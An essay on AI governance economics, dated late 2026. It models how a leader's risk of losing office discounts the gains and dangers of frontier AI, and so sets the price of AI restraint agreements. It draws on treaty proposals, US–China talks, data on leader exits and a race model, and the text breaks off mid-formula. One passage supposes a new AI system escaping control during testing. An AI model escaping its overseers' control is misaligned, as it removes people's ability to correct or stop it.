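# Leaders' time in office and the price of AI restraint

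## What would a state give up, and who decides what it is worth?

AI restraint is a state's agreement to delay or not develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems. A state that accepts restraint gives up income, military strength and scientific results that those systems might have brought. Many of those gains would have arrived years after the signing, when the leader who signed may have left office. A president with two years left and a ruler who expects to govern for another twenty could therefore value the same agreement differently, even if their countries would lose the same things. Political scientists and economists have studied how leaders' time in office affects foreign aid, treaties, oil and nuclear bargains. No known study measures the effect for AI, so applying that research to AI relies on inference.

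### What restraint would cost

Frontier AI means the most advanced general-purpose models of the day, which can write software, analyse documents and help with research. Few countries have companies that build them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), listed the US and China as the main "frontier AI states" in January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up.

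Proposals for restraint usually aim at systems beyond today's frontier. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect AGI to come first, and they worry that AGI able to do AI research would bring superintelligence soon after. What a state gives up depends heavily on which of the two a treaty forbids. A ban on AGI would deny it machines that can do nearly any office job, while a ban on superintelligence alone would not.

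There is no agreed estimate of how much a state would lose by restraining AI. Dennis and colleagues think advanced AI will almost certainly raise productivity growth by some amount, but they report that some economists expect a modest effect while others think governments should plan for far-reaching automation within a decade. The loss would also include military and diplomatic position. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the US technological lead, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors, and hurting industry and financial markets.

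Some of those losses could fall on the leader who agrees to restraint, as well as on later leaders. The forgone capabilities lie in the future, perhaps a few years away and perhaps much longer. But technology shares could fall on the day of the announcement, while the leader who signed is still in office to take the blame.

Restraint makes everyone safer, including states that never stop developing AI, but each state that stops bears its own losses, so it would want something in return. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the US alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a US–China agreement that nobody enforced on other countries would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer reached the frontier. Because a holdout could catch up, its restraint is valuable to other states, and it can bargain over what they offer. A package is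 the set of benefits they offer in return for restraint, with their timing and conditions. The leader's reservation price is the present value of the smallest package the leader would accept.

The compensation a leader would want for restraint depends heavily on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. A leader convinced that it would probably kill everyone gives up very little by not building it, and might hold back without compensation as long as others did too. Scher and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they expect most countries to sign an agreement once they understand the risks. A leader who thinks the risk is overblown would want compensation for everything they expected to gain from building it. Between the US and China, much of that compensation might be the other side's restraint. Money, technology and security guarantees matter more for countries that have less to fear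 from a rival's AI program, or that doubt the rival will keep its word.

### Three proposals

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit whose 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, ended badly for humanity. Its follow-up, *AI 2040*, describes what the group would like to happen instead, called Plan A. In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments reach a deal in 2029. They hold AI at about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, then pause until 2040 while researchers work on safety. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

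Each side would need to know that the other was not cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes auditors at registered data centres and in chip factories, who are meant to let the US government see what at least 98.5% of China's chips are doing, and let China see the same of US chips. Rodriguez and Cox, presenting the scenario, write that the slowdown would still involve "economic growth roughly doubling every year". That figure comes from a scenario and deserves little weight as a forecast, but it shows what the plan's authors think they are asking states to forgo, which is an even faster boom and the power that superintelligence might confer. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Axios for *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that it is worth recommending good policy even to an audience that probably won't listen.

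Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a harder stop. They would halt progress before AGI that could automate AI research, and keep it halted until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. The main tool is a cap on training, the computing process that produces a model. The cap counts floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs:

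- Above 10^24 operations, the agreement would ban the training run.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22, they could go ahead without asking.

By the paper's estimates, training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both already available in 2025, took about four and five times as much computation, respectively, as the ceiling allows. People could keep using existing models that are safe, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A council, initially just the US and China, would govern the agreement. The paper suggests offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions if that fails to persuade them. It concedes that the political will for such an agreement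 does not exist.

Neither of these proposals estimates what anyone's consent is worth. In the GovAI report, Dennis and colleagues come closer by describing three ways a frontier state could share the benefits of AI. It could share the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people; access to finished systems; or money, through cash transfers, company equity or a global development fund. Most of the report concerns poorer countries' growth and independence, but it also suggests tying benefits to compliance with safety rules, which is close to buying restraint.

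Five objections have been raised to sharing AI: it may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway, intractable because interests conflict, dangerous, at odds with the leading states' strategy, or a means of coercion. Danger and coercion seem to be the serious problems for a restraint deal. A state given chips in return for restraint would have the hardware it needs to break its promise. Access to a model that runs on someone else's computers carries less of that risk because the provider can switch it off, but for the same reason a cautious government may not want to depend on it. Cash avoids both problems, though a share of future AI profits pays nothing until the profits exist. The options also differ in how quickly a leader could benefit from them, which matters most to leaders who fear losing office.

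### Where diplomacy stands

No state has publicly agreed to AI restraint in return for compensation. As of early December 2026, the US and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents, and to keep people involved in certain military decisions.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported China's commerce ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place within the September round of trade consultations, alongside discussion of tariff cuts. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the title does not refer to the systems that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S.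 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the Dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its agenda covers methods for testing models before release, human control, and alerts about serious incidents. The plan contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

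Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the official Chinese account, Xi calls for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the account doesn't mention a military agreement (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even as Bessent described it, the agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but not what either country can build.

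Access to advanced chips would be an obvious thing for the United States to offer China in exchange for restraint. Instead, the Commerce Department tightened that access in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, including access to chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. The two countries are also discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in the consultations where the AI dialogue started. A negotiator could in principle trade tariff cuts for AI restraint, but there is no sign that anyone has tried. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

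### What a distant gain is worth today

Suppose someone did make an offer. To compare a payment now with gains that would have come years later, economists use discounting. Most people would rather have 100 today than a promise of 100 in ten years, and the discount rate expresses how strongly. If the yearly rate is *d*, an amount *F* due in *t* years has a present value of

present value = *F* / (1 + *d*)^*t*

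At 3% a year, 100 due in ten years is worth about 74 today. At 10% it is worth about 39.

If both people can take 50 today by giving up the 100, the first refuses, because 50 is less than 74, and the second accepts. Someone with a discount rate of about 7.2% would be indifferent, because ten years of discounting at that rate halves the value. The future gain is the same for both people, but they choose differently because they discount it at different rates.

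An impatient state discounts the later instalments of a package as well as the later losses from restraint, so whether it would accept less in return for restraint depends on when the losses fall and when the payments arrive.

A discount rate can also combine different motives. People may be impatient, they may expect to be richer later and so need the money less, or they may doubt that they will be around to receive it. An elected president or an embattled dictator has unusually good reason for that doubt, since either could lose office before the benefits arrive.

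### Whose discount rate?

Many finance ministries publish a discount rate for judging projects such as roads and flood defences, but a president does not have to use it at a summit. The leader negotiates and signs the agreement, and a leader who cares about being in office when the benefits arrive may in practice apply their own rate instead.

The US–China talks fit this picture reasonably well. Trump agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was publicly weighing restraint against that leadership and judging that restraint would give up too much. After the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne reported, Bessent played down differences he had voiced between the Treasury's views on chip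 controls and those of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". His statement is weak evidence that officials had no influence on the policy, because cabinet members tend to say this sort of thing and the disagreement had been real enough for him to voice it himself.

Leaders face limits. In the US, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress must approve any payment to another country. A president can make an agreement short of a treaty alone, but a successor can drop it just as easily. A ruling party may care about elections, or about keeping power, long after the current leader has left office. Companies own the models and employ the people who build them, and they would bear much of the immediate cost. Officials write the chip rules and would have to run the inspections.

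These groups discount the future at different rates. A civil servant in mid-career may be more patient than the president, and a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres may be less patient. Averaging their discount rates would misdescribe how the state decides, because most of these groups can block a deal and few can force one through. If everyone with a veto has to be satisfied, the package must be enough for whichever of them demands the most. A patient Senate can't make an unwilling president sign, so the leader's valuation matters even in a country with strong institutions, though another group with a veto may demand more.

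Plan A envisages a deal in 2029 and a pause lasting until 2040. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor would almost certainly sign for the United States. A president who took office that month and won re-election would have to leave in January 2037, with three years of the pause left. China has no limit on presidential terms, but Xi, born in 1953, would turn 87 in 2040.

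## How does the risk of losing office become a discount rate?

In the simplest case, a leader's discount rate is the yearly rate at which they would discount the future if they were sure of staying in office, plus the yearly risk of losing it. This doesn't account for leaders who care what happens after they leave, who know exactly when they will leave, or who can expect prison or worse when they do.

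### Adding the risk to the rate

Suppose an agreement will deliver a benefit worth 100 in *T* years, and a leader benefits only if they are still in office then.

Even a leader sure of staying in office would discount the future out of ordinary impatience. Pure time preference, written ρ (rho), is the yearly rate of this discounting. With continuous rather than yearly discounting, a benefit in *T* years keeps a fraction e^(−ρ*T*) of its value, where e is about 2.718. For small rates, the result is close to that of the yearly formula.

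The leader may also be out of office by then. Write *S*(*T*) for the chance that they survive in office for *T* years. The benefit is worth nothing to them otherwise, so its weight today is

weight = e^(−ρ*T*) × *S*(*T*)

The hazard of losing office, *h*, is the yearly rate at which a leader still in office loses it. If the hazard stays constant, the same fraction of surviving leaders drops out in every short stretch of time, and the chance of surviving shrinks in the same way as a discounted sum: *S*(*T*) = e^(−*hT*). Multiplying the two together gives

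weight = e^(−ρ*T*) × e^(−*hT*) = e^(−(ρ + *h*)*T*)

This is ordinary discounting at a rate of ρ + *h*. That total is the leader's effective discount rate, *r*.

Two equally patient leaders, both with ρ at 3%, can have very different effective discount rates. A secure leader with a hazard of 5% a year has an effective rate of 8% and can expect about 20 more years in office (with a constant hazard, the expected time left is 1/*h*). An insecure leader with a hazard of 20% has an effective rate of 23% and can expect about five. The difference is moderate for a benefit two years away, which has a weight of 0.85 for the secure leader and 0.63 for the insecure one. But a promise of 100 in fifteen years would be worth 30 today to the secure leader and only 3 to the insecure one.

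Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, reach the same result in a model with discrete time periods. They study whether voters can get good behaviour out of politicians by threatening to replace them. When turnover is random, they multiply the weight a politician puts on the next period by the chance of still being in office then. For example, the insecure leader above would give next year's payoff a weight of 0.97 if certain to stay in office, but with only an 82% chance of staying, gives it about 0.80.

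In the main part of their model, voters judge the incumbent on past performance, so turnover isn't random and the effective discount rate depends on what the politician does. The same would apply to AI restraint, since signing an unpopular agreement could raise *h*, the hazard of losing office. The simple formula treats *h* as independent of what the leader does, which is safe only when the agreement is too minor to affect whether they keep their job.

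The "insecure" leader's 20% hazard is roughly the historical average, and the secure leader is unusual. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, compiled data on 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. About 1,970 of them lost office in that period, over 10,938 yearly records, or 18% a year. The true figure is a bit higher, perhaps 22%, because the data give a leader who served from one June to the next two yearly records for a single year in power. The risk varies a lot around this average, including between democracies and autocracies.

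### What leaders count after they leave

So far we have assumed that the leader gets nothing from anything that happens after they leave office, as Kartik and colleagues do when they set a replaced politician's payoff to zero. That is reasonable for a salary or an official residence, but it seems too strong for a treaty, since former leaders may care about their country, their party, their family or what historians write about them.

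The legacy weight, λ (lambda), is the share of a benefit's value that a leader still counts if it arrives after they have left. With probability *S*(*T*) the leader is in office and counts the benefit in full. With probability 1 − *S*(*T*) the leader has gone and counts λ of it. The weight becomes

weight = e^(−ρ*T*) × [*S*(*T*) + λ(1 − *S*(*T*))]

Setting λ to zero brings back the earlier formula. Setting it to 1 removes the hazard altogether, because the leader no longer minds who is in office when the benefit comes. These are the weights for the same two leaders:

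| Leader | Legacy weight λ | Benefit in 2 years | Benefit in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure (*h* = 5%) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Insecure (*h* = 20%) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Secure (*h* = 5%) | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Insecure (*h* = 20%) | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Either | 1 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

A legacy weight of one half raises the insecure leader's fifteen-year figure about tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.33. The secure leader now values the distant benefit only 1.4 times as highly as the insecure leader does, down from nearly ten times. The insecure leader will almost certainly be out of office in fifteen years, so the value they place on the benefit depends almost entirely on how much they care about what happens after they leave.

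This makes it hard to predict a leader's behaviour from their survival odds. *h* can be estimated from historical data, but λ depends on what a leader privately cares about, and leaders have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. A guess at λ hardly matters for benefits a year or two away, but it can matter more than *h* for benefits a decade or more away.

A leader also need not have the same λ for everything. A president might hope to be remembered for averting a catastrophe, but have no such hope for a fund that pays out under someone else's name. λ could even be negative. If a rival is likely to take over the fund's money and would use it to win elections, the departing leader might prefer that the money never arrive.

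### Gains that arrive every year

The benefits of AGI probably wouldn't come as a lump sum. A country that had it would gain extra output, revenue and military strength each year from then on. Suppose that these gains start in year *T*, are worth 1 a year, and matter to the leader only while in office. Adding up the weights for every year from *T* onwards gives

value of the stream = e^(−*rT*) / *r*

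If the gains started today, the secure leader would value them at 1/0.08 = 12.5 and the insecure leader at 1/0.23 = 4.3. The secure leader's figure is 2.9 times as high, even though neither has to wait for the gains to start. Both would value a single payment today equally, but the secure leader values a stream of gains more because they expect to be in office for far more of it.

Secure and insecure leaders will disagree more about what AGI is worth to them if it arrives later. The ratio between their valuations is 3.9 if AGI arrives in two years and 27 if it arrives in fifteen, so they will disagree even if it comes soon. The same applies to yearly payments that a state might receive in return for restraint.

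Gains from AGI would presumably grow over time as companies and armies learned to use it. If they grew at 5% a year, the ratio at *T* = 0 would rise from 2.9 to 6, because more of the value would come in later years, when the insecure leader doesn't expect to be in office. A legacy weight lowers the ratio, to about 1.2 with a constant stream and λ at 0.5.

### Fixed terms and changing risks

Assuming a constant hazard is convenient but wrong for most leaders. A leader's chance of staying in office until year *T* depends on the hazard at every point along the way. If λ is zero, the effective discount rate for a benefit in year *T* is ρ plus the average hazard between now and then, so the rate can be very different for near and distant benefits.

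Fixed terms are the clearest example. A president in early December 2026 who must leave office in January 2029 and can't run again might face a 2% annual risk of death, resignation or removal before then. With ρ at 3%, this president discounts benefits within the term at 5% a year, which makes them more patient than the "secure" leader above. When λ is zero, a benefit due in December 2028 has a weight of 0.90, but a three-month delay, into March 2029, reduces the weight to zero. When λ is 0.5, the same delay reduces it from 0.92 to 0.47.

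The president is willing to wait for a benefit that comes before the handover, but a delay of a few weeks that pushes it past that date greatly reduces its value to the president. No single discount rate can describe both preferences, and an average rate would make the president seem too impatient during the first two years.

If the president can stand for re-election, the drop is smaller. With a 60% chance of winning and λ at zero, a benefit just after the handover has about 60% of the weight of the same benefit just before it.

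Rulers without fixed terms may face a risk that falls over time. A new ruler might be vulnerable until they have dealt with their rivals, and fairly safe afterwards. Suppose the hazard is 20% a year for three years and 5% a year after that. This ruler gives a benefit two years away a weight of 0.63, the same as the insecure leader does. A benefit fifteen years away gets a weight of 0.19, about six times the insecure leader's 0.03, because the ruler's hazard falls after the third year.

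This pattern of a high discount rate for the near future and a lower one for the far future resembles present bias, an extra discount on everything later than now that makes people abandon their own plans. But the ruler in this example has no reason to abandon a plan, because they compare year nine with year ten the same way today as they will when year nine arrives.

Leaders also don't know their own hazard. Suppose a leader thinks it is equally likely to be 5% or 20% a year. Their chance of lasting fifteen years is then 26%, the average of the survival chances under the two hazards (47% and 5%). Using the average hazard of 12.5% would give only 15%. The true chance is higher because a leader who lasts that long probably had the low hazard. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore makes a leader somewhat more patient about the distant future than their average risk suggests.

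A ruler in their seventies may become politically safer every year and still face a rising chance of dying in office. In Goemans's data, 177 leaders lost office through ill health, including natural deaths and suicides, so such losses are a fairly small part of the total risk for leaders in general. They would be a larger part for an old ruler with no serious rivals.

### When losing office means prison or worse

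The formula counts leaving office only as missing out on later benefits, but many leaders have had much more to lose. Goemans separated regular exits, which follow a country's rules and customs (losing an election, reaching a term limit, retiring), from irregular ones such as coups, revolts and assassinations. Goemans then recorded the worst thing that happened to each leader within a year of leaving.

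Of leaders who left office in a regular way, 92% retired safely. Of those who lost office in an irregular way, only 20% escaped punishment. About 41% went into exile, 22% to prison, and 18% lost their lives.

A leader who faces death after a coup need not discount the future more steeply than one who faces a pleasant retirement. If signing an AI agreement doesn't change the risk of a coup, the leader dreads a coup equally whether or not they sign, so the dread doesn't affect the choice. The weight on a future benefit still depends on the chance of being in office to receive it, and a leader who has lost office misses the benefit whether they are dead or retired.

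The punishment does matter when the agreement changes the risk. Suppose signing would raise the chance of a coup by 2 percentage points. On Goemans's figures, that means an extra 1.6 points of risk of exile, prison or death. A leader would want compensation for that risk as well as for any benefits they might miss, and the compensation for the risk could easily be the larger amount. An agreement that made a coup less likely would be worth more to the leader than the benefits it listed.

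No one has evidence on whether AI restraint affects the risk of a coup, but Goemans's results on war offer a rough comparison. Goemans used a competing risks model, which estimates a separate hazard for each way of losing office, and found that defeat in a war or an international crisis raised the risk of irregular removal but had no significant effect on the risk of regular removal. Goemans suggests that defeat gives officers a reason to seize power and overturn the peace, because it threatens their careers and the victors often limit the size and weapons of the losing army.

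An agreement that denied the armed forces advanced AI could give officers a similar grievance, though probably a weaker one, because the army would be losing something it had only hoped to have and other armies would be giving up the same thing. The comparison seems most relevant to states where the army is powerful and the leader already fears it, and has very little relevance where the military doesn't overthrow governments.

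The same concern about life after office may explain why some leaders persist with failing policies. Goemans argues that German and Russian leaders who realised they were losing the First World War kept fighting because of what they expected to happen to them afterwards, and that their overall chance of losing office can't account for it. A leader in a race to build AI could in principle also keep going because stopping looked personally dangerous.

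The legacy weight, λ, may also depend on how a leader leaves office. A leader in prison may take less satisfaction in an agreement they signed than a retired president who can give speeches about it. Suppose that λ is 0.5 after a regular exit and zero after an irregular one. In Goemans's data, about 27% of exits for reasons other than health were irregular, so the average λ would be about 0.37. The insecure leader's weight on a benefit in fifteen years would then fall from 0.33 to 0.25.

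### AGI forecasts and leaders' terms

All of these calculations need a value for *T*, and forecasters disagree about it by more than twenty years.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make forecasts at the early end of the range. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development by much. That is the right assumption here, because a leader deciding whether to accept restraint has to compare it with what would happen without it.

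Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expect AGI much later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, their median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, give a median date of 2047.

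Some of this gap comes from definitions. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, beats the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a human worker. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. But those conditions can hardly account for a difference of two decades.

The survey dates look too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, while AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. For example, the institute's own survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median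 expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

The early forecasts are also open to doubt. Less than three months before the November update, the most bullish of its authors gave only even odds of the automated AI researcher arriving before 2029. Their biggest reason for changing their minds was a report in which the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Because the forecast moved this far on one piece of evidence, it could move back. Still, a leader would be unwise to treat AGI in the next two years as a remote possibility.

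For comparison with those dates, Trump has a little over two years left in office. In China, the Communist Party will hold its next national congress in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *CPC initiates election process for delegates to 21st national congress* (2026). Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026) describes Xi Jinping as preparing for a fourth term with no heir and a leadership thinned by his purges. Party congresses meet every five years, so a fourth term would run until 2032.

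It's hard to say what the purges mean for Xi's risk of losing office. They could leave fewer people able to replace him, or they could be a sign that he sees real threats.

If AGI arrives in 2050, neither man will plausibly be in office. Xi would turn 97 that year. Their personal stake in the gains would then depend almost entirely on the weight they place on their legacy, and the difference between their terms would not matter.

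If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, both are likely to be in office. This greatly changes the calculation for Trump. With the numbers used earlier for a term-limited president, a benefit that comes after the handover has a weight of zero if λ is zero, and just under a half if λ is 0.5. If the same benefit comes at the end of 2027, its weight is about 0.95 for either value of λ. The gains that restraint would give up would no longer fall mostly to a successor, and neither would the dangers it would avoid, since a disaster caused by AGI could also happen during his term.

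If the gains from AGI began at the end of 2027, Trump and Xi would both still be in office, but Trump would have just over a year left there to benefit from them, while Xi would have nearly five years if he serves out a fourth term.

The speed of progress after AGI matters too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill 2025) argues that advanced AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade, while many institutions keep to rigid schedules. Presidential terms are among the most rigid. If progress sped up tenfold as soon as AGI arrived, Trump's last year would contain about a decade of progress at the old pace. The speedup would surely be more gradual, since factories and laboratories take time to build, but any acceleration brings gains forward into the terms of the people now in office, while the date of the next inauguration does not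 change.

AGI might also change a leader's risk of losing office. MacAskill lists AI-enabled autocracy among the challenges that rapid progress could bring. A ruler who believed that AGI would cut their yearly risk from 20% to 5% could expect about 20 more years in power instead of five. For that ruler, staying in office might be the main benefit of AGI, and outsiders would find it hard to offer anything as valuable.

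*T* is the date that the leader expects AGI to arrive, which may have little to do with published forecasts. Leaders who are unsure of the date will average over the possibilities, and for an insecure leader the early dates account for most of the value. Suppose a leader with no legacy weight thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in one year or in 23 years. For a single benefit that comes with AGI, the early date accounts for about 85% of the value to the secure leader with a 5% hazard, and for more than 99% of the value to the insecure leader with a 20% hazard. Persuading the insecure leader that the later date was really 2040 would barely change the value, but persuading them that AGI next year was half as likely as they had thought would cut it almost in half.

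## Does a short horizon make restraint cheaper or dearer to buy?

A leader who expects to lose office soon has little to gain from AGI that arrives in fifteen years, which tends to make restraint cheaper to buy. But such a leader also discounts the lower risk of catastrophe that restraint brings, which tends to make it dearer. The net effect depends on whether the future holds more gain or more danger, and on what the leader gets out of the race in the meantime.

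### The three parts of the price

Let *G* be the gains from AGI that a leader would give up by accepting restraint. Let *L* be the expected loss that restraint would avoid, meaning the fall in the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose for now that both would come in the same year, and write *w* for the weight the leader puts on that year, using the survival formula. The race also brings benefits today, *N*, such as investment, growth and the prestige of having the best models. The leader's reservation price is

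price = *wG* + *N* − *wL*

If AGI is five years away and the legacy weight is zero, *w* is 0.67 for the secure leader (a 5% yearly hazard of losing office) and 0.32 for the insecure one (20%). Take gains of 100 and current benefits of 10:

| Expected loss avoided | Secure leader's price | Insecure leader's price |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37 | 23 |
| 120 | −3 | 4 |

When the avoided loss is 60, the insecure leader needs less compensation to accept restraint, because they care less about a future that is good on balance. When it is 120, the secure leader would accept restraint without compensation and would give up something worth 3 to get the agreement, while the insecure leader still needs compensation worth 4.

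We can write the price as *N* + *w*(*G* − *L*). A shorter horizon moves the price towards *N*, lowering it when the gains from AGI (*G*) exceed the avoided loss (*L*) and raising it when the avoided loss is larger. A leader who expected to leave office within weeks would hardly care what AGI did afterwards, so in both cases they would ask for about 10 to compensate for the boom they would lose.

In the more dangerous case, a leader accepts restraint without payment only if *w* is at least one half. With a pure time preference of 3%, this requires the hazard of leaving office to be below about 11% a year, roughly half the historical average. So a typical leader could agree that AGI does more harm than good and still want payment for holding back.

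Because insecure leaders care mostly about *N*, they should care a lot about how much of the current boom an agreement would end. An insecure leader should want much more compensation for accepting Scher and colleagues' cap on training than for accepting Plan A, which would allow very fast growth during its slowdown, even if both meant giving up equal gains in the end.

### When the gains and the danger come at different times

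The gains and the danger may arrive at different times. Suppose the gains come in two years and the catastrophe, if it happens, in ten. With gains of 100 and an avoided loss of 120, the secure leader's price rises to 41 and the insecure leader's to 61. The insecure leader's price is higher because that leader expects to enjoy some of the gains and to be out of office before the disaster.

The result reverses if the danger comes in two years and the gains take ten. Even with an avoided loss of only 60, the insecure leader would show restraint without payment (a price of −18), while the secure leader would ask for 4.

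It's hard to say whether profits or a disaster would come first. Companies can earn money from a model on the day they release it, while a disaster might need years of wider use. But a new system could also escape control during testing, before it had earned anything.

The price also depends on the kind of catastrophe the leader fears. A financial crash after they leave office would be left to their successor, but human extinction would kill them even if they were no longer in office. For extinction, the legacy weight should therefore be close to 1, so both leaders would give avoiding it a weight of 0.86 at five years. If they still count the gains only while in office, an avoided loss of 60 gives prices of 25 for the secure leader and −10 for the insecure one. Insecure leaders might therefore be the easiest to persuade if they believe AI could kill them, and among the hardest if they think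 the worst outcome is a crisis their successor will have to handle.

### Forests and oil

No one can yet check these predictions against AI agreements. But owners of forests and oilfields face a similar choice between taking the benefits now and leaving them for later. Economists used to assume that owners who might lose their property would always take as much as they could right away.

Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, tested this across countries. In their model, the risk of confiscation works like a higher discount rate, just as the risk of losing office does. To measure the risk of confiscation, they estimated how investment varied with the type of government and events such as revolutions and assassinations, and built an index of ownership security in each country.

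Forests fitted the usual view. Between 1980 and 1985, a country one standard deviation less secure did worse on forest cover by about 2.3 percentage points, roughly half the average change in the sample. Oil showed the opposite pattern, with less secure countries drilling less and pumping a smaller share of their known reserves each year. The same difference in security went with a 46% difference in drilling and a 25% difference in the share pumped.

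Bohn and Deacon's explanation is that clearing a forest takes little more than labour, while oil requires wells, pumps and pipelines before anyone can sell a barrel, so an owner who might lose that equipment won't buy it. Once it is in place, though, a new threat can make the owner pump faster. When they looked at 25 countries individually, they found that oil production sped up as risk rose in Iran, Iraq and Oman but slowed in four others.

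This evidence has two serious weaknesses as a guide to leaders. When Bohn and Deacon allowed for fixed differences between countries, the index no longer had a significant effect on drilling or production, so some other feature of insecure countries could explain the oil results. The index also measures the risk to investors, which may differ from a leader's risk of losing office, since a dictator can be secure in a country where other people's property is not.

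Collier (2010), in *The political economy of Natural resources*, applies similar reasoning to rulers. He argues that threats of coups and rebellion shortened the horizons of governments in typical postcolonial states, and so discouraged them from investing in the capacity to tax and to run a legal system. Those investments take years to produce benefits, and someone else may be in power by then.

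Frontier AI looks like oil at first, since companies have to buy chips, buildings and electricity long before they have a new model to sell. An insecure leader who had to pay for these from the state budget would have good reason not to start, and *N* in the formula would be negative. If *N* were −10, with gains of 100 and an avoided loss of 60, the insecure leader would ask for only 3 to stay out of the race, while the secure leader would ask for 17.

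In the United States, though, private companies pay for most of the data centres, so a president gets the construction jobs and the rising stock market without having to find the capital. For the president, AI is more like a forest, because the benefits come quickly. The companies still face the oil owner's problem. If they expected the next government to ban their product or seize their computers, they would invest less, and the president would get a smaller boom.

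Outside money can help an impatient government in mining too. Davies and Dessy (2016), in *The Political Economy of Government Revenues in Postconflict Resource-Rich Africa*, studied Liberia and Sierra Leone after their civil wars. Liberia's government revenue had fallen from around $240 million before the war to about $46 million in 2003. Both governments began exploiting their resources on terms generous to investors, although they were poorly equipped to manage those resources. Liberia's government preferred initial payments, seemingly at the expense of longer-term benefits, and received $80 million in one-off payments between 2009 and 2011.

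Davies and Dessy attribute Liberia's hurry to an urgent need for revenue to consolidate the peace. The president won re-election in 2011, so fear of losing office may have had little to do with it. The case shows that a poor government can profit early from a capital-intensive industry if foreigners pay for access, but it is weak evidence about leaders' time horizons.

### Putting a leader into models of the race

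Formal models of the AI race usually treat each country as a single player, with one set of payoffs and no politician who might lose office. We can add such a politician to see what changes.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which stands for catastrophic risk. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates sees its chance of coming first fall from one half to *x*. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does if

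(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

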